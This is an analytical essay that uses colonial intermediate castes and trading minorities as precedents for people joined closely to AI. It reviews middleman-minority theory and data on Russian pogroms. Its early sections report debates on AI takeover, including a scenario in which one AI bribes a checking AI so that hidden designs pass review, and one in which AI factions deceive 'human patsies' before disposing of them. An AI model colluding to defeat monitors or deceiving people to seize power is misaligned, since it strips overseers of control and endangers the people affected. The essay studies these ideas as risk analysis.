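# Colonial intermediate castes and trading minorities as precedents for human-AI hybrid groups

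## What it means to stand between two sides, and why the question arises for AI

An intermediate group ranks or works between a dominant and a subordinate population. Colonial and imperial societies produced many such groups. The rulers were usually few and often could not speak the languages of the people they governed, so they relied on others to interpret, keep accounts, run telegraphs, lend money and sell cloth. Some of these go-betweens descended from both populations, while others had migrated from a third place. Their position could last for generations, but it came into question when the balance of power shifted, because each side then had to decide whether to count them as its own.

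The same question may come up for people who live or work closely with AI systems. If AIs and humans ever came into conflict, a person with an AI adviser, a brain implant or a business run by AI agents would have ties to both sides. Writers on AI risk already argue from colonial history, but they mostly discuss the conquerors and the conquered and mention the people in between only in passing.

### The basic terms

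Intermediate groups come in two main kinds. An intermediate caste is defined by descent, usually mixed, and has its own rank in law or custom. The Anglo-Indians of British India, who had both European and Indian ancestors, are an example. A middleman minority is an ethnic minority concentrated in trade, lending or brokerage between two populations, as South Asian traders in colonial Uganda were. Both kinds of group stand between a dominant side and a subordinate side, in most cases colonizers and colonized. The ranking can reverse, as it does after independence, when the formerly subordinate side governs and the group in the middle has to live under people who remember what it did for the old rulers.

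A group acts as a buffer when it absorbs hostility between the two sides or does work that would otherwise bring them into direct contact. A farmer who owes money to a foreign shopkeeper may blame the shopkeeper and never meet the governor whose taxes put him in debt. The dividing line is the distinction people use to tell allies from enemies in a conflict, and it can differ from the official ranking. A law may rank people by colour while a war splits them by region or religion, so a group that the law places in the middle can end up wholly on one side.

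Three more terms help explain why trading groups form and how they fare. A status gap is a social distance between rulers and ruled so wide that trade across it requires outsiders. A sojourner is a migrant who intends to go home or move on. Complementarity means that each group supplies what the other cannot easily supply or seize, which gives both a reason to keep the peace.

A human-AI hybrid group consists of people whose abilities or livelihood depend on close union with AI. The union is loosest for people who work in teams with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of research on such teams, describes a difficulty specific to them. The person and the machine each need a working model of what information the other has and what the other will do. Much of what looks like bad coordination happens because these models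 fail, and making either partner smarter does not fix this. Hybrid groups also differ in who bears the consequences of mistakes. In an all-human group the members who set the goals bear them, but in a hybrid group they need not. A manager who acts on an AI's advice during a conflict may lose a job or face a mob as a result, but neither will happen to the AI.

Further along are people whose trade would collapse without AI, followed by users of brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. At the far end are uploaded minds, hypothetical people whose mental processes would run as software. Leaving gets harder the further along someone is. An office worker can stop using AI, while an implant user may need surgery to remove the device. An upload would be unable to leave, because whoever controlled the hardware would decide whether it ran at all.

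### Would AIs take each other's side?

Hybrids stand between two sides only if AIs and humans form two sides, which is disputed. The worry that they will starts with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and especially with superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. If many such systems exist and have different goals, they might unite against humanity, or they might be too occupied with each other to do so.

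In *AGI ruin*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) considers a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals. He expects a stable outcome in which the superintelligences cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out, because only they can check whether a commitment will hold. A superintelligence can do this by reasoning about another's code, or about the range of things that code might be. Humans cannot reason reliably about such code, so they cannot take part in the agreements. The superintelligences do not have to like each other, as long as they can trust each other's commitments.

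*AGI Ruin* applies this to the popular safety idea of having AIs watch one another. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the world with staples. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through, and a checker able to verify the commitment has every reason to accept. For readers who distrust this reasoning about commitments, he offers a cruder version in which the designer hides in its blueprint the code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two.

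The argument applies only once AIs can read each other well enough to rely on the result. Before then, AIs might still need people, and a hybrid group would have its best bargaining position.

### The case from European conquest

Two years before Yudkowsky's list, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) described three historical cases of a small, divided force conquering a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor, and ruled first through him and then through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture for Portugal the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, and had largely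 succeeded by 1513, although his enemies had more cannon in several battles.

None of these men led a united side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, Pizarro fought a civil war against other conquistadors while conquering Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo attributes their success to a modest lead in technology combined with a lead in strategy and diplomacy. He thinks the lead in strategy and diplomacy came from experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese had done this sort of thing before and their opponents had not. All three men also relied on local allies.

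From this he draws a scenario for AI in which humans fight "humans-with-AI-advisers". The advised faction wins, but by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers. The people who obey them are in effect an intermediate group, which the advisers use to put down the people who don't.

Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. When readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, he limited his claim to times of chaos, then dropped the limit after reading three long histories. To the charge of picking convenient examples, he answers that three such conquests from one corner of Europe in one period can hardly be luck. That is a fair reply, but Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself supposes, so the three cases are less independent than they look. He also gives the fate of Cortés's allies only one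 sentence, saying that the Spanish later betrayed them in violation of the treaties they had signed. For anyone interested in the middle position, that claim needs much more checking than his account of the battles.

Rivals can also close ranks against a weaker party without reading each other's code, because they communicate faster and more fully with each other than with the weaker party. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* illustrates this with a story. Two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in the territory of a small tribe, and a clever member of the tribe offers each of them help against the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but it fails because the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets him, and they share a history he does not know. Each uses his offer as a bargaining chip in talks he never hears about.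 Eventually one nation makes the other a better offer than any he could propose, and they settle at the tribe's expense without needing any loyalty to each other.

The schemer in this story tries to act as a go-between and loses because he lacks what engineers would call bandwidth. Backers of brain-computer interfaces say the devices would provide more of it. One could therefore argue that humans closely joined to AI might get a part in negotiations, but the story doesn't show whom they would represent.

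### Hanson, Barnett and the objection from shared society

The economist Robin Hanson replied to this way of thinking in *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), published 18 days after Yudkowsky's list. He expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, with many competing suppliers, similar prices and gradual improvement. AIs would slowly take over roles that people now hold, such as employee, supplier or soldier. Competition already limits the harm people do in those roles, since a tenant can change landlords and one army restrains another. Hanson sees no reason for that to stop when the landlord or the general is an AI. Clever AIs would face other clever AIs, and humans would have their own AI advisers.

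He views loss of control similarly. Managers already sometimes take control of a firm from its owners, and officers sometimes take control of an army from its government. Societies have ways of handling these takeovers, and liability insurance can cover much of the damage to bystanders. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would coordinate to merge into a single system and so escape these checks.

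Kokotajlo took this up in the comments on a LessWrong linkpost to Hanson's essay. He wrote that European powers fought each other constantly and yet divided up much of Africa, Asia and South America more or less peacefully. A Native American who expected the European balance of power to protect them if they signed treaties and registered as one more nation would have been disastrously wrong.

Kokotajlo then considers what happens if all the AIs but one join with the humans to defeat the one left out. The winners must choose whom to exclude next, and by then the AIs have grown stronger relative to people, so the human partner is more of a burden than a help. He also argues that an AI faction that ignores civilian deaths can fight more freely than one with human friends to protect, and that fairly early on, lying becomes a better way to win human support than telling the truth. He therefore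 expects a period in which each AI faction has "a bunch of human patsies", after which the factions settle their conflict and dispose of the humans. He adds that rival factions may never form if most AIs are copies of one model or come out of similar training.

Hanson replied in the thread that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but he doubted they would naturally form a coalition against us. Kokotajlo had compared humans facing AIs to horses facing humans. Hanson answered that horses are terrible at coordination, and that they did not build humans or raise them in a horse society where each human began in the service of a particular horse. AIs would start out inside human firms, laws and habits, each working for somebody.

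Kokotajlo granted that building the AIs is a huge advantage, provided people use it to solve alignment or to limit what the systems can do. He thought that being part of society counts for little by itself, and illustrated this with an imagined country. In 1500, Atlantis is an agrarian island whose cliffs protect it from any invading army. The Atlanteans trade with Europeans, buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers, but their religion forbids them to learn foreign languages or understand European ideas. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy, although the Atlanteans set the terms on which all of them, or their forebears, arrived. Kokotajlo found it absurd to think the Atlanteans would still be safely in charge.

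Kokotajlo's conclusion about Atlantis is hard to dispute, but it depends heavily on the two laws, which also rule out any group between the two sides. Without them, Atlantis would have interpreters, Atlantean partners in European firms and children of mixed marriages. Kokotajlo deliberately included the laws to represent his belief that people will never keep up with AIs however hard they try. Anyone who hopes to merge with AI is betting against that belief, so we can't use the example to determine what would happen to them.

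An economic model gives Hanson some support. Henry Thompson (2025) models when a greedy superintelligence would refrain from taking everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, the AIs compete for them and take less from them. If a single AI has them trapped, it still benefits from what they produce, so it has a reason to leave them able to produce it. Both results seem to require that people keep producing something an AI wants, which Kokotajlo expects them to stop doing.

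Which side an AI faction takes may also depend on who can make the better offer. A faction that breaks with other AIs can inform on them, which is very valuable to humans. Humans can back their offers with contracts and courts, whereas AIs that plan to overthrow the legal order have to rely on each other's word or find some other guarantee. But humans may not offer enough, and they may be unable to tell an honest informer from a dishonest one when they can't understand the evidence.

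Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI forecasting, rejects the idea that humans and AIs form two sides. He sees AIs as additional agents with values of their own, who will quarrel among themselves as people do, with humans on several sides. "Misaligned" is then a relative term. An AI that escapes from an American laboratory and works for North Korea is misaligned with the laboratory but aligned with North Korea. Differing values alone do not explain war, since people with clashing aims live under common laws for long periods. Wars come when the institutions that keep the peace break down, and Barnett sees no particular reason for the resulting conflict to divide humans from machines.

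If he is right, hybrids would belong to one coalition or another, like everyone else, rather than stand between two sides. He and Kokotajlo agree more than they seem to about how such a war would begin, because both expect alliances that mix AIs and people. They disagree about whether the human allies would still matter when it ends.

### Two predictions

Optimists predict that hybrids will erase the line between humans and AI. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the central passage. Altman argues that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be, but that a single team whose members all care about each other would not. He therefore calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he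 sees is that humanity starts digital intelligence off and then fades away.

The argument that merging would resolve the conflict between humans and AI depends on several further assumptions. The first is that everyone merges. If only some people do, perhaps the rich or the reckless, there will be three populations instead of two, with the new one between the others. The second is that the AI cares about the person it merges with. Dependence doesn't ensure this, since a person can rely on an AI for every thought without the AI caring about them. The third is that merged people stay merged. If the human part is slower, competition will favour hybrids that contain less and less of it.

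The Foundation for American Innovation commentary objects on different grounds, arguing that Altman assumes merged beings will multiply, while science fiction often imagines people fusing into fewer and fewer minds, and at the limit into one. Fusing into one mind would certainly remove the dividing line, but few people would count it as a success. This evidence comes from novels and shows only that "merging" can mean very different things.

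OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced on 15 January 2026 that the company was joining the first funding round of Merge Labs, a laboratory whose mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence. Altman is a co-founder of the laboratory in a personal capacity. Merge Labs plans to combine biology, devices and AI in interfaces that connect to the brain at much higher bandwidth. The announcement describes a convenient way for anyone to use AI and does not mention rival species, so it does not endorse the 2017 argument. It is still relevant to that argument because OpenAI expects such interfaces to rely on AI that interprets the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. An AI system would then stand between the hybrid's brain and the hybrid's actions, and whoever supplied that system would have considerable influence over who could be a hybrid and on what terms.

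The pessimistic prediction is that hybrids become a buffer which both sides later attack. In the early years AIs would need people who can sign contracts, own property, appear in court and win other people's trust. People who cannot follow what the AIs are doing would need someone to explain it and deal with the AIs for them. Hybrids could do both jobs and prosper, but they would also take the blame for decisions they had only passed on. Later, AIs that can act for themselves would no longer need human fronts. Kokotajlo describes this part of the prediction. The other part is that humans who feel cheated or threatened may turn on the hybrids first, because neighbours with implants are easier to reach than data centres.

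The pessimistic prediction is an inference from the history of middleman minorities. Nobody seems to have applied the theory of those minorities to human-AI groups, so the prediction deserves no more confidence than such an inference allows. We can at least use history to learn how often each outcome occurred and under what conditions. For any past group, the useful facts are what it did for the dominant side, who decided its membership, what each side did when the balance of power shifted, and what happened to the members.

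## How sociologists and economists explain groups in the middle

The fear that human-AI hybrid groups would prosper as go-betweens and later come under attack draws on theories about minority shopkeepers, moneylenders and rent collectors. Sociologists developed most of these theories between the 1950s and the 1970s, and economists later expressed parts of them as equations. The theories differ on why a minority ends up in the middle, and therefore on what would make its position safer. Research on groups of mixed descent developed separately and focuses more on belonging than on trade.

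### The status gap and the buffer

The sociologist Edna Bonacich's *A Theory of Middleman Minorities* (1973) traces one explanation to Irwin Rinder's article "Strangers in the Land" (1958–59). In Rinder's account, a status gap keeps lords and peasants from trading directly, because a lord who haggles with peasants loses standing. An outsider has no place in the local ranking and so can deal with anyone. The sociologist Robert Park argued in 1939 that foreignness also helps in business, because a shopkeeper with no relatives in the village finds it easier to insist on payment.

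Hubert Blalock named these groups "middleman minorities" in a 1967 book on minority relations, according to Karen Manges Douglas and Rogelio Saenz's encyclopedia article *Middleman Minorities*. He argued that in quiet times an elite protects such a minority because it needs the minority's services. When the peasants come close to revolt, protecting the minority becomes risky, and the elite can save itself by standing aside and using the minority as a buffer. The minority is too small to resist and has no allies among the peasants.

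Blalock had "peasant-feudal" societies in mind. The anthropologist Walter Zenner, in *American Jewry in the Light of Middleman Minority Theories*, observes that most explanations of this kind assume a premodern setting. This assumption is a problem because the groups often outlast such settings. Chinese traders in Southeast Asia and Indian traders in East Africa stayed in business after the colonial rulers left. Bonacich adds that Chinese, Indian and Jewish migrants take up similar occupations in country after country, whether or not a status gap exists there.

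She also rejects the view that hostility alone pushes minorities into trade. Discrimination usually drives a group to the bottom of society, so it can't explain why some groups land in the middle.

### Bonacich's model

Bonacich starts instead with the migrants' plans. She argues that all the middleman minorities she examined began as sojourners, although to include Jews, Armenians and Parsis she has to count a lasting attachment to an ancestral homeland as sojourning. People who expect to go home put up with long hours and spend little so they can leave sooner, and they avoid investments that are hard to sell or carry. Moneylending suits them because the capital comes back quickly, whereas an orchard or a factory would tie it up for years. Bonacich therefore considers "middleman" a misnomer, since tailors, barbers, goldsmiths and vegetable growers can also sell up and leave, and so fit her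 model as well as traders do.

Sojourning also holds the group together. Migrants have little reason to form close ties with neighbours they intend to leave, and good reason to stay close to people they will live among again. They lend to each other at low interest, share information and hire relatives. An employee accepts poor pay because the owner will probably help him open his own shop. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese-owned laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, compared with 49 in white-owned laundries.

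Thrift and cheap, loyal labour let these firms undercut competitors until the group dominates whole lines of business. In Stamford, Connecticut, in 1938, for example, Jews made up about 5% of the population and owned 15 of the 16 men's clothing stores.

This success creates conflict with several parts of the surrounding society, each for its own reasons:

- Customers, tenants and borrowers want lower prices and rents. Before Africans attacked Indian shops and homes in Durban in 1949, many of them were renting land for shacks from Indian landlords and paying rising prices in Indian stores.
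- Competing businesses can't match the group's costs. White farmers in California made this complaint about Japanese farmers, and a 1919 state report used it to argue for a tougher law against Japanese landholding.
- Workers fear that the group's low labour costs will drag down their own pay. In 1937 a Los Angeles union asked Japanese grocery clerks to join it. They refused, and the union picketed their employers.

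People who otherwise disagree can also unite against the group's separateness. They accuse its members of being clannish, sending money abroad and having no loyalty to the country. Bonacich thinks these accusations have some basis, because the group does hold economic power and does keep apart. She says she is explaining the hostility, not justifying it.

This puts her at odds with Blalock over scapegoating. If a minority only took the blame for the rulers, hostility should be weak where there is no alien ruling group. But Thailand had no such group, and Thais resented Chinese traders for the same reasons that Africans in Durban resented Indian ones. In her view even extreme measures have a logic, because governments turned to harsher measures as milder ones failed. When they reserved import licences for local businessmen, for example, many recipients sold them to Chinese traders, who had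 the capital and contacts to use them. This explanation accounts well for discriminatory licensing and perhaps for expulsion, but poorly for the murder of people who owned no shops.

Hostility then reinforces its own causes by isolating the group, making the homeland more attractive as a refuge, and closing off other occupations. Many members stay for good, because war or conquest prevents their return or because they earn more than they could at home, but they go on living as if they might leave. Members can escape this cycle by settling fully, which means marrying neighbours, joining their organisations and working for them. Bonacich expects the middleman minority to disappear when enough people do this. She thinks chain stores and supermarkets hasten its disappearance by making family shops less profitable.

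### Groups that meant to stay

The weakest part of the model is its starting point. *Minorías intermediarias y la consolidación de la sociología de la empresarialidad étnica* (Alberto Riesco-Sanz, 2020), a Spanish review of this literature, collects the main objections. Zenner pointed out that some sojourners never become middlemen and that some middleman minorities clearly intend to stay. Alejandro Portes, and separately Howard Aldrich and Roger Waldinger, argued that sojourning may instead discourage migrants from opening businesses abroad. A migrant saving for a shop at home will take any paid job abroad, while a political exile with no home to return to has more reason to open a business in the new country.

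Bonacich called sojourning necessary but not sufficient, so sojourners who never open shops don't contradict her theory. Traders who always meant to stay are a greater difficulty for it. She later gave sojourning less weight without abandoning it. Douglas and Saenz also note that many middleman minorities in the United States have settled or plan to, and they consider blocked access to other careers at least as important as culture.

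Another dispute is about timing. Sheldon Stryker argued that suspicions of disloyalty matter mostly where a nation-state is forming or struggling to centralise power. Bonacich replied that middleman minorities have economic rivals everywhere, but that these rivals differ in their power to act on their hostility. The two explanations are hard to tell apart at independence because a new state is forming while local businessmen are gaining influence over it.

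Bonacich tested her ideas with the historian John Modell in *The Economic Basis of Ethnic Solidarity*, a 1980 study of Japanese Americans. The immigrants' children went into small business or the professions, with the better educated choosing the professions, and the grandchildren moved further toward the professions. Small business and ethnic ties, both family and associational, supported each other, as her model requires. But people in small business were only slightly more attached to ethnic values than others were, though small business was more strongly linked with religion. The findings fit her account of how a group leaves the middle better than her account of what keeps it there. The study covers one group in one country, and the United States government had interned that group during the Second World War, which broke up much of its earlier economy.

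### Why exclusion can be an advantage

The economist Martin Mandorff, in *Social Discrimination and Occupational Specialization* (2005), offers an explanation that doesn't depend on sojourning or a special culture. Economists usually expect discrimination to hurt a minority by restricting whom it can trade with. Mandorff considers a minority that trades freely with everyone but socialises only with its own members, and shows that this social exclusion can make the minority better at business than the majority.

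His model assumes that traders do better when more of their friends and relatives are traders, because they exchange news about prices and find it harder to cheat people they know socially. It also assumes that people socialise at random within their own ethnic group. In an invented example, a society has 100 people in the minority, 900 in the majority and work for 80 traders. If all the traders come from the minority, 80% of each trader's friends are also traders, compared with about 9% if they all come from the majority. The minority traders are therefore more productive, even though everyone in the model is equally talented.

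Mandorff proves that when a society needs no more traders than the minority has members, it is most efficient for the minority to supply all of them. The advantage comes from a group's size matching the size of the trade, so if the society needed 900 traders, the majority would have the advantage. Under an additional assumption about how fast the benefits of contact grow, the efficient arrangement switches abruptly from minority to majority traders as the trade expands. The minority's success also has a drawback, because its members have fewer people to choose from as friends and spouses.

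Kerr and Mandorff (2021), in *Social Networks, Ethnicity, and Entrepreneurship*, tested a later version of this theory on 131 immigrant groups in the 2000 United States census. They measured how far the self-employed in each group clustered in particular industries. Their measure of isolation was the share of people who had immigrated as children and married within the group. Clustering was about 0.6 standard deviations higher when group size was one standard deviation smaller, and about 0.3 higher when isolation was one standard deviation greater. It was 1.8 standard deviations higher in the smallest and most isolated groups than in the largest and least isolated.

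Discrimination could cause both isolation and clustering, so the two economists also followed groups from 1980 to 2018, which removes the effect of any disadvantage that stays constant. They still found a link between isolation and clustering.

Chance can decide which trade a group enters. Gujarati Indians in the United States are 84 times more concentrated in running motels than other immigrant groups. The first entered the business in 1942, when he and two farm workers took over a Sacramento hotel whose Japanese-American owner had been sent to an internment camp. Relatives could then give later arrivals advice and money for a motel, but would have known nothing about running a florist's.

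Motel owners, however, do not stand between rulers and ruled. Mandorff explains why a small, isolated group specialises, and his argument would apply to a harmless specialty as well as to moneylending. We cannot use it to predict who will attack the group or when.

### When a government lets the minority take the blame

The economists Yann Bramoullé and Pauline Morault (2021) take up that question in *Violence against Rich Ethnic Minorities*, using a model close to Blalock's account. In the model, a political elite governs and collects rents from sources such as oil or foreign aid, a rich minority runs the taxable economy, and a poor majority earns little but can turn violent. Each group cares only about its own material gain.

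The elite moves first, choosing a tax on the minority and a payment to the majority. The majority then decides whether to stay quiet, overthrow the elite or attack the minority. Violence destroys a fraction of the wealth at stake, and the majority divides the rest. The economists interpret a low fraction to mean that the majority is good at acting together. An overthrown elite flees with whatever it has hidden abroad, and a minority under attack loses everything. The majority receives the elite's payment only if it leaves the elite in power.

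Suppose, for example, that the elite has rents of 100, the minority earns 80 and the majority earns 200. The tax that raises the most money takes half of the minority's income. Of the 40 collected, 20 is lost to costs, so the elite ends up with 120 and the minority with 40.

| Share of wealth that violence destroys | What the elite does | Elite ends with | Minority ends with | Majority ends with |
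|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Taxes the minority and pays the majority nothing | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| 30% | Taxes the minority and pays the majority 24 to stay quiet | 96 | 40 | 224 |
| 20% | Drops the tax, pays the majority 20 and lets it attack the minority | 80 | 0 | 240 |

If violence destroys half of everything, a revolt would leave the majority with 160 of the original 320. The majority already has 200, so it doesn't revolt. If violence destroys 30%, a revolt would leave the majority with 224, so the elite has to pay it 24 to prevent one. If violence destroys 20%, the majority would get 256 by revolting, and the elite would have to pay 56 to keep the peace, leaving itself with 64.

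The elite can do better by making the minority a more tempting target than itself. It gives up the tax, which leaves the minority with its full 80, and hands 20 of its own 100 to the majority. The majority would now get 240 from attacking either side and only 220 from staying quiet. The model assumes that the majority attacks the minority when the two targets are equally attractive, and a slightly larger payment would make the minority the better target. The elite keeps 80 instead of 64, while the majority gets less than the 256 it would have had under the bought peace.

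The same comparison gives the general conditions. Let G be what the elite holds after taxing the minority, P the majority's income and Y the minority's income before tax. The majority is tempted to revolt when the share a revolt would destroy is below G / (G + P), which is 37.5% in the example. If the elite buys peace, it keeps that share multiplied by (G + P). If it sacrifices the minority, it keeps only Y, because it must not look richer than the minority it offers in its place. The elite therefore prefers sacrifice when the share is below Y / (G + P), which is 25% in the example.

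This formula applies when the minority earns less than the elite's rents. If the minority earns somewhat more, the elite only has to lower the tax and need not pay anyone. If the minority is still richer than the elite after full taxation, it is the natural target, so the elite can keep taxing it and do nothing to prevent an attack.

Bramoullé and Morault conclude that the elite sacrifices the minority only as a last resort, since a surviving minority can go on paying taxes. Violence becomes more likely when the majority is poorer or better organised and when the minority is richer. Larger rents usually make it less likely, because the elite can afford to buy peace. They also conclude that an elite can always stay in power if there is a rich minority. Without a minority in the example, an elite that could live abroad on 30 would flee if violence destroyed less than 10% of wealth, because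 buying peace would leave it with less than 30.

Kenya is one of their illustrations. Daniel arap Moi, who became president in 1978, at first protected Indian businesses and steered profitable opportunities to a few of them. Food shortages followed in late 1981, and in February 1982 he publicly blamed Indians for them. During a failed coup that August, looters attacked Indian homes and shops. Moi remained in office until 2002. The sequence fits the theory, but Moi used accusations, whereas the elite in the model uses tax cuts and payments. Bramoullé and Morault treat propaganda as a substitute for these, which is reasonable but leaves the model's most distinctive prediction without an example.

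The economists also consider what happens when the minority and the elite intermarry. The elite then loses something when the minority suffers, so it taxes the minority less and protects it more. In Indonesia, General Suharto did business with Chinese tycoons and suppressed anti-Chinese protest, as this version predicts. But rioters attacked the Chinese in 1998 as Suharto fell. The economists reply that when people see the minority and the rulers as one group, sacrificing the minority no longer saves the rulers. The reply is plausible, but without a way to tell in advance how close the two groups must be for this to happen, the theory can fit both protection and violence.

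Minorities seem to be safer when they have ties to the majority. Madagascar's long-established Chinese and Indian communities have similar wealth, but the Chinese suffer fewer kidnappings and attacks on shops. The Chinese are mostly Catholic and often marry Malagasy people, while the Indians rarely marry outside their community.

The model does not let a minority buy off its attackers, support the opposition or withhold skills that the majority needs, any of which could protect it. Bramoullé and Morault expect less violence where the majority needs the minority's skills. Statistical studies of pogroms in the Russian Empire and riots in Gujarat give more direct evidence on this than Bramoullé and Morault's own international comparison, in which some of the differences could be due to chance.

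### Mixed descent and the open door

Blalock classed groups of mixed ancestry, such as the Eurasians of Indonesia, as middleman minorities. Bonacich objected that people with relatives on both sides lack the advantages of a stranger, and that Eurasians did not concentrate in trade. An intermediate caste therefore needs a different explanation, in which the most important factor is whether the dominant group will accept its members.

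Robert Park introduced the "marginal man" in a 1928 essay on migration as a person who lives between two cultures that have not fused and is not fully at home in either. His leading example was the Jew who had left the ghetto, but he thought people of mixed descent were often in the same position. In his account, conquest or migration brings two peoples together, some individuals absorb both cultures, and the conflict between the peoples continues in their minds. Park also saw benefits, because such a person can look at both societies with some detachment.

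His student Everett Stonequist turned the idea into a life history in *The Marginal Man* (1937), which discusses Anglo-Indians, the Cape Coloureds and the Indo-Europeans of Java. A child first takes on the outlook of the dominant side without seeing any difficulty. Then the young person is rejected, perhaps by a school, a club or an employer, and learns that the dominant side does not regard them as one of its own. Some keep trying to gain acceptance, some become go-betweens, and some withdraw. Others join the subordinate side and lead it, using what they learned from the people who turned them away.

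Milton Goldberg objected in 1941 that people who grow up among many others in the same position have their own culture, including schools, churches and marriages, and need not feel torn. H. F. Dickie-Clark, who studied Coloured people in Durban in the 1960s, separated the marginal situation from the marginal personality. A law can give someone an ambiguous rank without causing any inner conflict. Stonequist's scheme also allows so many responses that almost any life would fit it. The useful part is its claim that rejection changes loyalties, which historians can test by checking whether people defected to the subordinate side after particular exclusions.

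In *Neither Black nor White* (1971), the historian Carl Degler asked why Brazil and the United States, both former slave societies, developed such different race relations. His answer was the "mulatto escape hatch". Brazilians recognised people of mixed African and European descent as a separate category, whose members could rise in ways that were closed to black people, whereas Americans generally classed anyone with known African ancestry as black.

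The hatch deprives the subordinate side of possible leaders, because it gives ambitious people of mixed descent a reason to distance themselves from black people and seek acceptance by whites. They had no such reason in the United States, where Frederick Douglass, whose father was probably white, became the most famous black opponent of slavery.

Sociologists who later examined Brazilian data doubted that the escape hatch gave people of mixed descent much advantage. Nelson do Valle Silva used a 1976 household survey to compare the earnings of white, brown and black Brazilians. He found that brown and black workers were at a similar disadvantage relative to white workers, even after he allowed for differences such as education. This is strong evidence against a general advantage for people of mixed descent in the 1970s, but weaker evidence about the period of slavery, which ended in 1888.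 An escape hatch could also divide subordinate groups even if only a few people got through, as long as many others hoped to. Degler's argument depends on that hope, so records of what people petitioned for and whom they married may be a better test of it than average wages.

### Rival predictions

The theories disagree on several points that the historical cases can help to settle:

- If a status gap creates the middle position, the group should lose its role when the gap closes, for instance at independence. Bonacich expects it to stay in trade and face more hostility, since its local competitors now have a government behind them.
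- If sojourning keeps people in trade, groups that give up the idea of returning should move into other work. On Mandorff's account they should keep their specialty as long as they socialise and marry among themselves, whatever their plans.
- If violence grows out of business conflict, customers, competitors and workers should lead it, even under a secure government. If rulers sacrifice minorities to save themselves, most attacks should come when the government is in danger and has stopped protecting the group.
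- Marriage and friendship with the majority should make a rich minority safer. Close ties to the rulers alone should protect it only while the rulers stay in power.
- If Degler is right, an intermediate caste will side with the dominant population as long as some members can hope to join it. If Stonequist is right, closing that door will send some of them to lead the other side.

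## Jewish middlemen in the Russian Empire and Muslim traders in Gujarat

A single episode, such as the looting of Indian shops in Kenya in 1982, can illustrate a theory of middleman minorities but can't test it, because anyone can pick an episode that fits. A test needs many towns or districts with the same minority, where neighbours attacked it in some and left it alone in others. Economists have assembled such records for Jews in the western Russian Empire and for Muslims in Indian towns. Religion rather than mixed descent set both groups apart, so the results are relevant to trading minorities but have little bearing on colonial mixed castes such as the Anglo-Indians.

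### Jews in the Pale of Settlement

Russia acquired the largest Jewish community in the world when it annexed much of Poland-Lithuania between 1772 and 1795. The government confined most Jews to a western region called the Pale of Settlement, which covered today's Belarus and Moldova, and parts of Ukraine, Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Russia. It gave them the legal status of merchants and barred them from farming in most of the region. These rules lasted until the February Revolution of 1917.

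According to the 1897 census, 4.8 million Jews lived in the Pale, 11% of its population. They were 92% of the grain traders and 37% of the moneylenders, but less than 1% of the farm workers, in a region where 70% of working people were peasants. Few Jews lent money for a living, and many more were tailors, cobblers or pedlars. Double taxation and limits on where they could live and work kept most of them poor.

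Under Polish rule, Jews had been a buffer between the nobles and the Orthodox population. Some managed estates for the nobles, and they became victims when the Orthodox population rose against the nobles in 1648 and 1768. By the nineteenth century, Jews had no special relationship with the crown. They dealt mainly with peasants and townspeople, and were intermediaries between the countryside and the market more than between rulers and their subjects.

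A pogrom was a mob attack on Jews, with looting, beatings and often rape or murder. Most pogroms came in three waves, in 1881–1882, 1903–1906 and 1917–1921. They varied greatly in severity. In Balta in 1882 the mob killed two people and pillaged about 1,200 houses and shops, while estimates of the death toll in Odessa in 1905 range from 300 to 1,000.

### Harvests, crises and occupations

Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, set out to explain when and where these attacks happened. They divided the Pale into 576 squares, each half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, and followed each one from 1800 to 1927. They counted 638 pogroms, excluding attacks that police or soldiers carried out alone.

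No harvest records cover the whole period, so the economists relied on spring temperatures that climatologists had reconstructed from sources such as tree rings and old documents. An extremely hot spring cut the grain harvest by about a fifth. The reconstruction misses the drought of 1880–1882, just before and during the first wave, so for those years they used records of the government's emergency grain shipments to stricken provinces. The results do not depend on this correction. The economists also identified years of high grain prices throughout the Pale, which followed crop failures in the main grain-growing areas.

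The periods of political turmoil are the years of every violent succession, lost war, invasion, general strike and revolution, plus the year after each. Investors demanded higher interest on Russian bonds during these periods, which suggests that the list captures uncertainty about the future. The Jewish share of each occupation in each place comes from the 1897 census.

The economists then estimated the chance of a pogrom in each square and year. The main term in their equation multiplies three quantities: whether a shock occurred, whether the year was one of turmoil, and what share of the local moneylenders or grain traders was Jewish. The equation also includes a separate average level of violence for each square and each year, so a place that was always violent, or a year that was violent everywhere, cannot produce the result.

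| Situation | Effect on the yearly chance of a pogrom |
|---|---|
| Crop failure or high grain prices in stable times | About zero |
| Local crop failure during turmoil | Up 2.9 percentage points |
| High grain prices during turmoil | Up 3.8 points |
| Local crop failure during turmoil, if all moneylenders are Jewish rather than none | 6 points higher |
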